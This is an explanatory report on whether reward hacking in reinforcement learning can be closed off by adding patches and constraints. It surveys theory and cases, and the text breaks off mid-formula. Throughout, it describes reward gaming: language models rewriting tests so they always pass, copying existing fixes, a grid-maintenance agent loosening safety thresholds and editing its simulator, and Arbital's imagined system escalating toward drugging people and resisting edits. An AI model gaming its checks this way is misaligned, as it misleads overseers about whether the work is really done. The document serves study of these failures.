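# Can Reward Exploitation Be Closed Off by Adding Constraints One at a Time?

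## What reward exploitation is and what closing it off would mean

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. At each step the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that it more often takes the actions that led to high reward. This process produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy more exactly as a mapping from the history of everything the system has observed and done to a probability for each possible next action. A chess program's policy picks moves, while the policy of a language model that writes software picks the next stretch of text or the next command to run.

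The true objective is what designers actually want, such as a clean house or a repaired program. Training needs a score that a computer can calculate millions of times, so designers choose a proxy reward, which only approximates the true objective. Often the true objective is too vague to compute. Sometimes it is easy to check but still useless for training. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack, where a program can detect a win at once, but wins are so rare that a system rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers commonly train on the game's running score instead.

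Reward exploitation means scoring high on the proxy reward while failing the true objective. In a well-known case, researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners using the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in circles to hit them each time they came back. The boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

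Many recent cases involve software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the system gets a description of a bug and a copy of the code repository as it stood on some past date, and earns a reward if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. Passing the tests is the proxy reward, and a correct repair is the true objective. *Countdown-Code* (2026) defines exploitation using two binary rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the test script returns "True", the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem, and exploitation is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A model can exploit the reward by changing the numbers in the problem or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

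Researchers also call this reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these as synonyms or closely related terms. In this report, an exploit is a particular behaviour that achieves reward exploitation, such as circling the lagoon. A channel is a distinct route by which exploits reach the reward. Looking up a published repair is one channel, and tampering with the tests is another.

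In principle, a reward with no exploits exists, and Leike and colleagues give a short proof. If there is at least one history in which the system behaves as its user intends, a reward given only for such histories makes intended behaviour optimal. The proof does not help anyone write that reward down, because doing so requires specifying which histories those are.

### Four kinds of patch

In practice, designers find an exploit, add a patch, train again and look for the next exploit. This cycle is the patching loop, and it can be long. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of language-model agents, records 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments in a single run, with a new audit every one to three days. Many of those fixes dealt with crashes and broken tasks, but 60 environments had leaked some form of the reference answer to the system that was supposed to work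 it out.

Patches work in different ways, and the differences affect whether the loop can end. The simplest patch is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward when a specified behaviour occurs. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests one on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, where a robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true objective counts deliveries to the bin. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot reached a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 0. Osei then subtracted 2 points whenever the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still holding dirt it had picked up, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning to the training data. The new policy had a proxy score of 23 and a true score of 2.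 Because the proxy score did not change, someone watching only the sensor could not have told the two policies apart.

Osei's accounts for the final policy still show one unit of cost, even though the rug was gone. Since the robot covered nothing, that unit must be dirt it picked up and never delivered. A penalty makes an exploit less rewarding, but a system may still use it.

A constraint is a stated limit on behaviour that designers keep separate from the reward, so that no amount of reward can buy it off. In Osei's world the gain in proxy score over an episode always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of offences. If designers cap the offences at K, the true score can therefore never fall more than K below the proxy gain. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train the capped version. It also rests on the fact that this world contains exactly two ways to fool the sensor,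 and the cost covers both. (Limits of this sort are the basis of the constrained decision process, the formal model behind constrained reinforcement learning.)

Designers can also remove an action. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that controlled the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor and kept it stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists feared it would break, so the team removed those coils from the available actions and retrained the system. Leike and colleagues explain why a block is preferable to a large penalty. Later rewards can make up for a penalty, and a system that is exploiting its reward has large rewards to come. A shield is a more elaborate block that stops any action after which a stated safety rule could no longer be guaranteed.

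The remaining kind of patch repairs the environment or the grader and leaves the system's reward and actions unchanged. The *Maco-RL* team (2026) found that models copied existing solutions, so it deleted the leftover code and version history that contained those solutions. It also restored the protected test files so that a model's edits could not affect its score. In a game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues describe, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and carry it away forever across an endless plane. The researchers fenced in the playing area, which is a repair, and also deducted reward for straying outside it, which is a penalty.

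Designers cannot simply forbid some exploits, because the same behaviour is sometimes useful. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer, Cursor's coding model, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Banning the questions would also have removed the ones users want when a request is ambiguous, so the team changed the reward function instead.

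### A worked example with five policies

An invented example can help show how many patches are needed. In it, a system has only five possible policies, training always finds the one with the highest proxy score, and the designers will accept any policy with a true score of at least 50. Only policy D, the honest one, meets that threshold.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score | Ban needed? | Ban needed if D scored 96 on the proxy? |
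|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 95 | 0 | Yes | No |
| C | 90 | 10 | Yes | No |
| D (honest) | 80 | 80 | No | No |
| E | 70 | 0 | No | No |

Training first produces A. The designers ban it and train again, which produces B, whose true score is still zero. They ban B and get C, whose true score is 10. The loop is now one ban away from success, though its results so far would look like failure. Once C is banned, D is the best-scoring policy left, and the loop stops. The designers never need to ban E, which is as worthless as A, because D outscores it.

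Suppose D had scored 96 on the proxy. Only A would have scored higher, so one ban would have been enough, even though B, C and E would be as bad as before. The number of patches needed therefore depends more on how many exploits outscore the acceptable policy with the highest proxy score than on how many exist. Closure is reached when no exploit that is still allowed outscores that policy, so the highest-scoring behaviour still allowed is also acceptable by the true objective.

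This requirement is weaker than some in the theoretical literature. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats the proxy reward and the true reward as two rankings of the same policies, and calls the two rewards hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. With D at 96 and A banned, the example is still hackable by that definition, since B beats C on the proxy but loses to it on the true score. The example is still closed, though, because D beats both B and C.

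Designers can therefore also move toward closure by raising the score a system can earn without exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft-playing system that found a glitch in the game's recipe book. The glitch made an item appear in the system's inventory, and the system was rewarded for it without having made anything. These phantom items couldn't be used to make better tools. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once a system can reliably reach the later stages of the game, where rewards are higher, it stops using the glitch without anyone having to forbid it. A version first trained on recordings of the opening minutes of human play never got stuck exploiting the glitch.

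The example depends on two assumptions that may not hold in real training. One is that the bans leave the honest policy available. If a poorly designed ban on C also rules out D, the best policy left is E, and exploitation resumes at a lower score. This risk is practical, since *Avalon-M1* lists honest work blocked by its own safeguards among the problems its team had to fix.

The other assumption is that training reaches the best-scoring policy. Skalse and colleagues chose their strict definition partly because real training often stops short of it, and *Avalon-M1* gives an example. The task in one environment was to write a program that runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A program that printed "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest score. This was an E, an exploit that the honest policy outranked, yet 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. A system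 that has not yet learned to do better can get stuck on an easy exploit, so designers may have good reason to patch some exploits even when closure doesn't require it. The usual remedy in *Avalon-M1* was to change the scoring so that constant answers earn roughly nothing.

### Three meanings of "closed off"

People who say they have closed off reward exploitation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

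The most modest claim is that the known exploits are blocked. Designers can check this by trying each exploit again, but the claim does not cover exploits that nobody has found. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment where models looked for loopholes in simulated social rules, such as those for drug patents and credit cards, while the simulation patched each loophole as it came up. Over 100 rounds, the models' best scores levelled off early, but the models kept finding new loopholes to the end. A long list of blocked exploits is therefore poor evidence that few remain. The number of loopholes found does not show whether closure failed either, because closure depends on how the remaining loopholes score compared with acceptable behaviour.

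Closure itself is the stronger claim that no remaining exploit outranks acceptable behaviour. Re-running old exploits cannot establish it, because the claim covers every policy the system could arrive at, including those no one has seen. In the five-policy world, we can check closure by reading the table. In Osei's grid, we can prove it because there are so few ways to deal with a piece of dirt. But nobody can list every policy available to a language model with a command line, so we can't check closure there in the same way as in the five-policy world.

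The strongest claim is that closure lasts as the system grows more capable or gains tools. Another case from NetHack shows why this is hard to establish. One task in the game rewards a system for reaching a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues recount how a new training method appeared to succeed 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier methods. Its developers then found that the system stayed on the first level, ate a hallucinogenic mould, and waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, which triggered the reward. The loophole had always existed, but earlier methods had not found it. The developers suspected that theirs did because it searched more thoroughly. In terms of the earlier example, a sixth policy with scores of 98 and 0 had been in the table from the start, but less capable systems could not reach it.

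New tools can have the same effect. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) cut its coding model off from the network during training so that the model could not download existing repairs. That protection lasts only as long as the isolation does, and some tasks need a connection. Greater capability can also help the designers. The Minecraft case suggests that it can raise the honest policy's score from 80 to 96, and then exploits that once needed a ban no longer do. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each system.

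There are five competing views on whether, and how, designers can close off reward exploitation for good by blocking exploits. One is that a list of prohibitions can never be complete. Supporters of constrained reinforcement learning think the problem is mixing prohibitions into the reward, and would state them as separate limits. Supporters of shields would permit only actions that provably keep a safety rule intact. Others would limit how hard the system optimises instead of listing exploits. The most hopeful view is that fixes generalise, so a patch for one exploit also removes others that its authors never saw. Much of the disagreement is about whether the patching loop ends and where exploitation goes when designers close one channel, which are both questions of fact.

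## The case that a list of prohibitions can never be finished

People who doubt that the patching loop can end usually point to what a system does right after a ban. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, gives the argument its name. Suppose a system ranks some behaviour highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about it. The system's next choice is often the most similar behaviour that the penalty misses, because whatever made the banned behaviour score well usually makes similar behaviours score well too. In the earlier table of five policies, we should expect B to look a lot like A.

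Each gain in capability also gives the system new options, and some of them will lie just outside the existing bans.

### The happiness example

Arbital describes an imagined system whose goal is human happiness, defined by people's brain states. At first the system does pleasant things, such as telling jokes and helping landladies with the rubbish. This encourages its programmers to make it more capable, and it then plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever the system gives a human heroin. A slightly smarter version plans to give people cocaine instead. The programmers penalise every drug on the official schedule, and the next version plans to research a new drug that isn't on the schedule.

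The programmers then manage to define a broader category, which covers an AI forcing any psychoactive drug on a person. The system now plans to build a separate machine to do it. Once the penalty covers machines, it plans to pay people to do it, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalise persuasion too, the system goes back to the rubbish, and all seems well. But its capability keeps rising until it could alter human brains to release huge amounts of their own opiates, then look after the bodies. By this time the programmers can no longer edit the system if it resists.

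The programmers in Arbital's story see every plan before the system acts on it, and the system lets them rewrite its goal until the last step. Even with these advantages, their fixes work only for a while. In Arbital's general statement of the pattern, each penalty moves the system to a behaviour that seems acceptable, but the trouble returns when the system becomes more capable and more policies become available to it. A developer could accept this argument and still expect a patched system to behave well until somebody makes it more capable.

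According to Arbital, the pattern should appear only when three conditions hold. The system has to be searching for whatever achieves a goal, so that blocking one route leaves it looking for others. The domain also has to be too rich for anyone to describe every neighbour of a banned behaviour. Noughts and crosses isn't rich enough, because designers who forbid the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none works like the centre. Finally, the designers must lack an exact test of success. Chess is too large for anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to define good play.

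The argument therefore applies much better to helpful answers to vague requests, which are hard to specify in the way happiness is, than to mathematical proofs that a computer can check, which have a clear test of success as chess does.

Telling a system to pursue the goal without doing anything weird and harmful sounds simple, Arbital argues, only because human concepts compress a great deal. The word "poisonous", for example, covers a set of molecules with a very complicated boundary. If human values are complicated in the same way, a handful of labelled bad examples will not define the boundary of "harmful". Stuart Armstrong replied in *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that a system might learn the general rule behind a series of specific patches. Instead of a list of prohibitions, Arbital recommends restricting a system to categories of behaviour that designers have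 actively approved.

In the comments on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of this but doubted its practical importance. He thought nobody was likely to build an advanced system that maximises a goal minus some improvised penalties, because that design looks doomed for many reasons. He expected reasonable people to be working mostly on better designs. Current practice only partly supports him. Developers such as the *Avalon-M1* team do patch at scale, though mostly by repairing environments rather than adding penalties to a goal.

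### Eurisko and the tournament rules

In the early 1980s, a real program went through a shorter version of the cycle in the happiness thought experiment. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford, searched for useful rules of thumb. Lenat applied it to a tournament of the game Traveller in which entrants design battle fleets. Eurisko won easily in 1981, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*.

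Lenat recounts in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that one of its discoveries was to use warships as fuel tenders, the supply ships that each fleet had to hold back from the fighting. The rules set a minimum tonnage for tenders but did not require them to be weak. When a front-line ship took moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but players had only used it in desperation, near the end of a battle close to stalemate.

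The tournament directors disliked the tactic and changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took longer. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole rewarded a damaged ship for firing on itself and sinking, because a slow ship would have reduced the whole fleet's agility. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, in an Alignment Forum entry on Eurisko, report that the directors announced their changes a week before the contest and that Eurisko won again. The directors then told Lenat that they would cancel the tournament if he entered a third time, and he agreed to stay away.

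Eurisko is limited evidence about patching because the rules were revised only once. The win was also partly Lenat's, since he checked the program each morning, removed errors and unpromising ideas, and sometimes added ideas of his own. Still, a ban in the five-policy table only removes a policy, whereas the directors' changes also altered how every other fleet performed and made some worthless designs good. A patch that changes the environment or the scoring can therefore create exploits as well as remove them. The directors finally solved their problem by excluding the competitor who was searching for loopholes, after rules about tenders had failed to solve it.

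### Why a capped proxy stays hackable

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues gives the pessimistic view a more general basis. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies identically. The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means the set includes some policy and every policy you can reach by slightly changing its action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. So if a non-trivial proxy ranks policies differently from a non-trivial true objective, it will put some pair of policies in the wrong order.

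The reason is geometric. A policy's value is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the reward for each combination multiplied by how often the policy visits it. Those frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each combination, with later steps counting for less. Skalse and colleagues use an unscaled version that they call visit counts. If we plot every policy at the point given by its occupancy measure, the value under each reward rises in the same direction everywhere. When the directions for two rewards differ, even slightly, some short step raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, and an open set always has room for that step.

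Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show that whether a proxy reward can be hacked depends on the set of available policies. Cleaning the attic, the bedroom or the kitchen is worth 1 point each to the owner, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose one of the eight fixed plans, such as "attic and kitchen" or "nothing", the proxy never puts two plans in the wrong order, although it sometimes ties plans that the owner would rank. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean only the attic on half of all days and nothing on the rest, which averages 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. The proxy ranks the attic policy above the kitchen policy, the reverse of the owner's ranking, so the same two rewards are now hackable.

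Skalse and colleagues show that misordered pairs occur even among good policies, not only among poor ones that training never produces. Their theorem applies both to the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best score and to the set of policies that act almost without randomness, because each set contains an open set.

Finite sets of policies are different, as the eight cleaning plans suggest. Skalse and colleagues also proved that for any such set and any reward, there is another reward that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first and unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about systems that plan inside a learned simulation, makes a small correction to this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The original version required only that at least two policies have different visit counts.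 But with exactly two policies, a second reward can only rank them as the first does, reverse that ranking or tie them, and none of these satisfies the theorem. The same paper also gives a different proof of the open-set theorem, based on how each value changes as the action probabilities change.

The finite result shows that a suitable proxy exists but not how to find it, and real policies do not come in short lists. Narrowing the comparison further can still give useful guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the best policy under that proxy and a reference policy. This rules out one important mistake, in which training on the repaired proxy produces a policy that scores above the reference policy but is actually worse.

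Skalse and colleagues do not discuss patching loops, but their theorem has a direct consequence for them. What follows is an inference from their result, not a claim of theirs. Treat each patch as a constraint that caps how much of some named behaviour a policy may show on average. Suppose designers have imposed any finite number of caps, and at least one policy stays strictly below all of them. Mix a tiny amount of random action into that policy, so that it occasionally takes every action. If the amount is small enough, the policy still stays below every cap, because average behaviour changes smoothly with the action probabilities. For the same reason, so does every policy close enough to it. These neighbouring policies form an open set, and the caps allow all of them. The theorem therefore applies to what is left after patching. A non-trivial proxy that was not equivalent to the true objective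 at the start is still hackable after the thousandth cap. (The caps cannot have made it equivalent, since two rewards that agree throughout an open set agree everywhere.)

The words "strictly below" matter because no policy has slack if designers remove an action altogether. The theorem then applies only to the smaller environment without that action, where the proxy might rank policies correctly. It would do so in Osei's cleaning grid if the robot could not commit any offences, because the proxy gain would then count only deliveries.

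As in the five-policy table, a hackable proxy can rank an acceptable policy highest. Suppose the cleaning robot's proxy gave half a point for cleaning the kitchen. With random policies allowed, it would still be hackable, because it would score cleaning only the attic on nine days out of ten above cleaning only the kitchen every day. But cleaning all three rooms every day would score highest under both the proxy and the true objective, so the designers would have closure without adding any patches.

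The harm from a reversal can also be small. Osei's guarantee limits the loss even when the capped proxy stays hackable, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that practitioners may not care about small reversals.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Many reversals are harmless, they argue, because training is unlikely to produce a complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true score, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They also list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives to relying on a reward alone. But the theorem does mean that, as long as the caps leave room to spare and the proxy is not equivalent to the true objective, designers can't assume that every rise in the proxy score is harmless.

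### How much a safe reward would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address the highest-scoring policy directly. They accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they identify it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes raise the score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

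Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true objective a reward must contain if a highly capable system is to maximise it safely. A simplified version of their model shows how it works. Imagine an endless list of outcomes, each of which is safe with probability p. Only a fraction a of them can be reached in the environment that the system will actually face, and the designers do not know which ones when they write the reward. If they want the system's chosen outcome to be safe with probability at least V, the reward must carry at least D/a bits of information, where

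D = V log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p)).

The quantity D measures how hard it is to do better than a random pick. The designers have to divide by a because the outcome they would most like to recommend will probably be unachievable, so they need a long list of alternatives.

If 1 outcome in 100 is safe, 1 in a million is reachable and designers want even odds of safety, the formula gives a D of about 2.3 bits and a total of about 2.3 million bits. That is a manageable amount, roughly the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive totals by assuming that safe outcomes are far rarer. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designers would need millions or billions of outcomes. By their formula, one terabyte would mean that only about one outcome in two to the power of eight trillion is safe. The strength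 of the argument depends heavily on whether such odds are realistic.

The result also depends on an assumption that Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the main theorem, the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so designers who learn that breaking a white vase is bad learn nothing about breaking a blue one. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a version in which outcomes fall into groups with a shared value, and argue that the total stays just as large. That argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. This seems unlikely for a broad group, such as every outcome in which no vase breaks, because some member of the group will nearly always be reachable. When one is, the designers need few alternatives.

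Another assumption matters more for patching: the designers in the simplified model write the reward without learning anything about the particular environment, whereas a patch responds to what a system did in the environment it faced. If the designers knew which outcomes were reachable, the same reasoning would require about 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Real patching lies in between, because each round reveals one exploit and not the full set of reachable outcomes. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against writing a complete list beforehand, but weaker evidence against extending a list over time. Marklund and colleagues name learning people's preferences during operation as one possible remedy.

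### What happens to the qualities nobody measures

Bans describe what a system must not do, but many exploits consist of neglecting something that the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about, only some of which the proxy reward covers. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering others. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. This is because the system can lower any omitted attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

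A service that recommends content illustrates the model. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the two that are easiest to measure, perfect optimisation raises each of those to about 7.1 and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1. A service that started above 14.1 ends up worse than it began.

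In this example the minimum is zero, and the loss is under a third of the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when losses have no limit. This happens if moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result then holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however capable the optimiser is. Adding attributes one at a time does not guarantee a limit on the loss until the proxy includes every attribute that can fall that far.

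The same paper also shows, however, that an incomplete proxy can work if the designers keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designers choose a new proxy at regular intervals, using the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources each one uses. In the recommendation example, those are always the most neglected attributes. Every proxy is still incomplete, but each update improves the true objective as long as the most important attributes are not all equally important. If the system also leaves unlisted attributes alone between updates, and the designers pair the most and least important attributes each time, the process converges on the best possible state.

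The guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The designers must know how much each attribute matters at each point, and the system must not change the world faster than they can react. The system must also not waste resources, so that anything it takes from an omitted attribute goes into a measured one. If it can waste them, it could destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in score, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. The designers must also remain able to change the proxy, an ability the programmers in the happiness story lose.

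### Exploitation as an equilibrium

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward to drafting a contract, because both require turning intended goals into something that can be put into practice, and part of those goals is lost in the process. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When pay depends on measured results, these workers shift effort toward the tasks that are easier to measure. Teachers paid by test scores, for instance, have reason to spend more time on tested material and less on encouraging curiosity.

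Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI and conclude that reward exploitation is a structural feature of training and not a bug that developers can fix. They start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher could reject:

- The quality of work has more than one dimension, such as accuracy and clarity.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than exist.
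- The system responds to the evaluation.
- The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and a fixed share of all pairs of tools add another.

The system in the model behaves as if it gave each dimension a weight. For a dimension that the evaluation checks, the weight is λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is how much the designers value the dimension and r is how much it counts toward the reward. For an unchecked dimension, the weight is only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap, which measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designers' goals that the system has absorbed, drives behaviour. From the first four axioms and an alignment gap above zero, they prove that the result is always worse than the ideal, and that the system never puts more effort into an unchecked dimension than the designers would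 want and typically puts in less.

A small case shows what this means for patching. Take three dimensions that matter equally, with output in each equal to the square root of effort. Total effort is 1, all values of w and r are 1, and λ is 0.9. A checked dimension then has a weight of 1 and an unchecked one a weight of 0.1. The system does best when effort is proportional to the square of the weight, which gives these results:

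| Dimensions checked | Effort on each checked dimension | Effort on each unchecked dimension | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.04% | 0.98% | 1.19 |
| 2 | 49.75% | 0.50% | 1.48 |
| 3 | 33.33% | – | 1.73 (ideal) |

When the designers start checking a second dimension, effort on the third falls by almost half, from 0.98 to 0.50 percent. Someone who looked only at the third dimension would conclude that the patch had backfired. Yet the total value rises from 1.19 to 1.48, because the gain in the second dimension is far larger than the loss in the third. Displacement, the shift of exploitation into other channels after one is closed, can therefore be real while the patch is still well worth making. (How large displacement is in real systems is a matter for measurement.)

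Reducing the alignment gap can raise total value even more than adding a second check. If λ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the evaluation checks only one dimension, the total value is 1.63. Wang and Huang argue that developers should work on both together, since each makes the other more valuable.

Their other main result concerns tools, such as web search or a command line. T tools form T(T − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with the square of T. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. Suppose each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, and designers can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools they can cover 50 of 55 dimensions, or 91 percent. With 100 tools they can cover 500 of 5,050, or about 10 percent. Wang and Huang quote Lin, a former lead of the team behind the Qwen models, who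 warned that better tools make a model more useful but give it more ways to exploit its reward.

### Testing the axioms

Most of Wang and Huang's axioms are easy to accept. Useful work does have several qualities, effort is limited, and training would be pointless if systems did not respond to it. The result depends most on the axiom that evaluation is always incomplete. Once we assume that some dimensions go unchecked and that the system gives them less weight than the designers do, under-investment in those dimensions follows almost immediately. Because the proof assumes that evaluation is incomplete, it can show how incomplete evaluation distorts behaviour, but not that evaluation has to be incomplete.

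Wang and Huang defend the axiom by arguing that a signal cannot carry everything about work that has more dimensions than the signal. They consider the objection that one grader could judge the whole piece of work at once, and reply that such a grader returns a single number, which is only one dimension of feedback. Their own model undermines this reply. Its reward is already a single number, a weighted sum of the checked qualities. In the bottom row of the table, that number reflects all three qualities in the right proportions, and the system divides its effort ideally. A score doesn't have to describe the work completely, as long as it rises and falls with each quality by the right amount. Whether a real grader's score does this is an empirical question that an axiom can't settle.

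Wang and Huang accept that evaluation can cover every dimension in formal verification, where a computer proves that a program meets its specification, but they consider this unrealistic for general AI. Evaluation can also cover every dimension in Osei's grid. The axiom is plausible for open-ended work, but it is hard to test because, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, the number of dimensions depends on how the analyst divides up quality. An analyst who finds that an evaluation covers everything can always split one dimension into two and declare the evaluation incomplete.

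Wang and Huang's standard of success is also stricter than closing off reward exploitation requires. Their model counts any departure from the ideal division of effort as reward hacking, however small. If the designers would accept a total value of 1.4, they can check two of the three dimensions and never check the third. The model also has no equivalent of rewriting a test, because effort always produces something of value and the worst the system can do is misdirect it. The model therefore describes padded or flattering answers better than it describes tampering. Wang and Huang do suggest that a sufficiently capable system would start to degrade the evaluation itself, but they present this as a conjecture with an incomplete proof.

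The result about tools depends on further assumptions. It counts every dimension equally, but most pairs of tools may matter very little. If so, a fall in coverage from 91 to 10 percent could matter much less than it seems. The result also assumes a fixed minimum cost for each check, which might not hold if one automated grader can cover many interactions. Wang and Huang's claim that distortion keeps growing as coverage falls relies on their earlier result about under-investment, which proves that distortion exists but not that it grows.

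They propose an experiment that would give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities of its work that the evaluation ignores. If they are right, those qualities should get worse as tools are added. They leave the experiment to future work.

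## The case for constrained reinforcement learning

In Arbital's happiness example, the programmers had to decide how many points to subtract for each offence. Supporters of constrained reinforcement learning would avoid that choice by stating each prohibition as a separate limit and letting the training algorithm work out how much weight each one needs.

The case for constrained reinforcement learning is mainly practical. A designer can often say how much of a behaviour is tolerable without knowing how large the penalty for it should be. For example, a game studio may want a character to stay out of lava 99 percent of the time. To get that result with a penalty, the studio has to guess a number, train the character, look at what it does and guess again.

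### Rewards with separate limits

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process lists a system's possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and the reward for each step. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. A cost is a number for each step, just like the reward. It might be 1 whenever a robot is in a forbidden area and 0 otherwise. The task is to find the policy π that

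maximises R(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i.

Here R(π) is the policy's average total reward, Cᵢ(π) is its average total for cost i, and dᵢ is the limit on Cᵢ(π). These totals usually give later steps less weight by multiplying the reward and costs t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

If designers know exactly how the environment works, and it has a finite number of states and actions, they can solve this problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient standard solutions. They choose an occupancy measure instead of choosing a policy directly. Write ρ(s, a) for the discounted share of time that the system spends in state s taking action a. The linear program is to maximise

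Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

while keeping every ρ(s, a) at or above zero and meeting two sets of conditions:

- Σ ρ(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) dᵢ for every cost i
- Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s

The first set contains the designers' limits. The second ensures that some policy could produce these shares of time, by requiring the time spent in a state to match the chance μ(s) of starting there plus the chance of arriving from somewhere else. Designers can then get the policy from the solution, since in state s it takes each action in proportion to its ρ(s, a).

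Under constraints, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, even though an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic best policy. A new example with three policies shows why.

| Policy | Proxy score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the limit on average cost is 1. Policy A exceeds the limit, and B has a cost of zero. The best choice is to follow A a quarter of the time and B the rest, for an average proxy score of 8.5 and an average cost of exactly 1. The system never uses C, because B scores more at the same cost.

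### How training sets a price on each limit

Nobody can write out this linear program for a language model or a walking robot, which have far too many states. Most methods use the Lagrangian instead, a formula that combines the reward and the limits:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

Each λᵢ is a multiplier, a number of zero or more that acts as a price per unit of cost i. At fixed prices, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty in the reward. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current prices and updating each price by the rule

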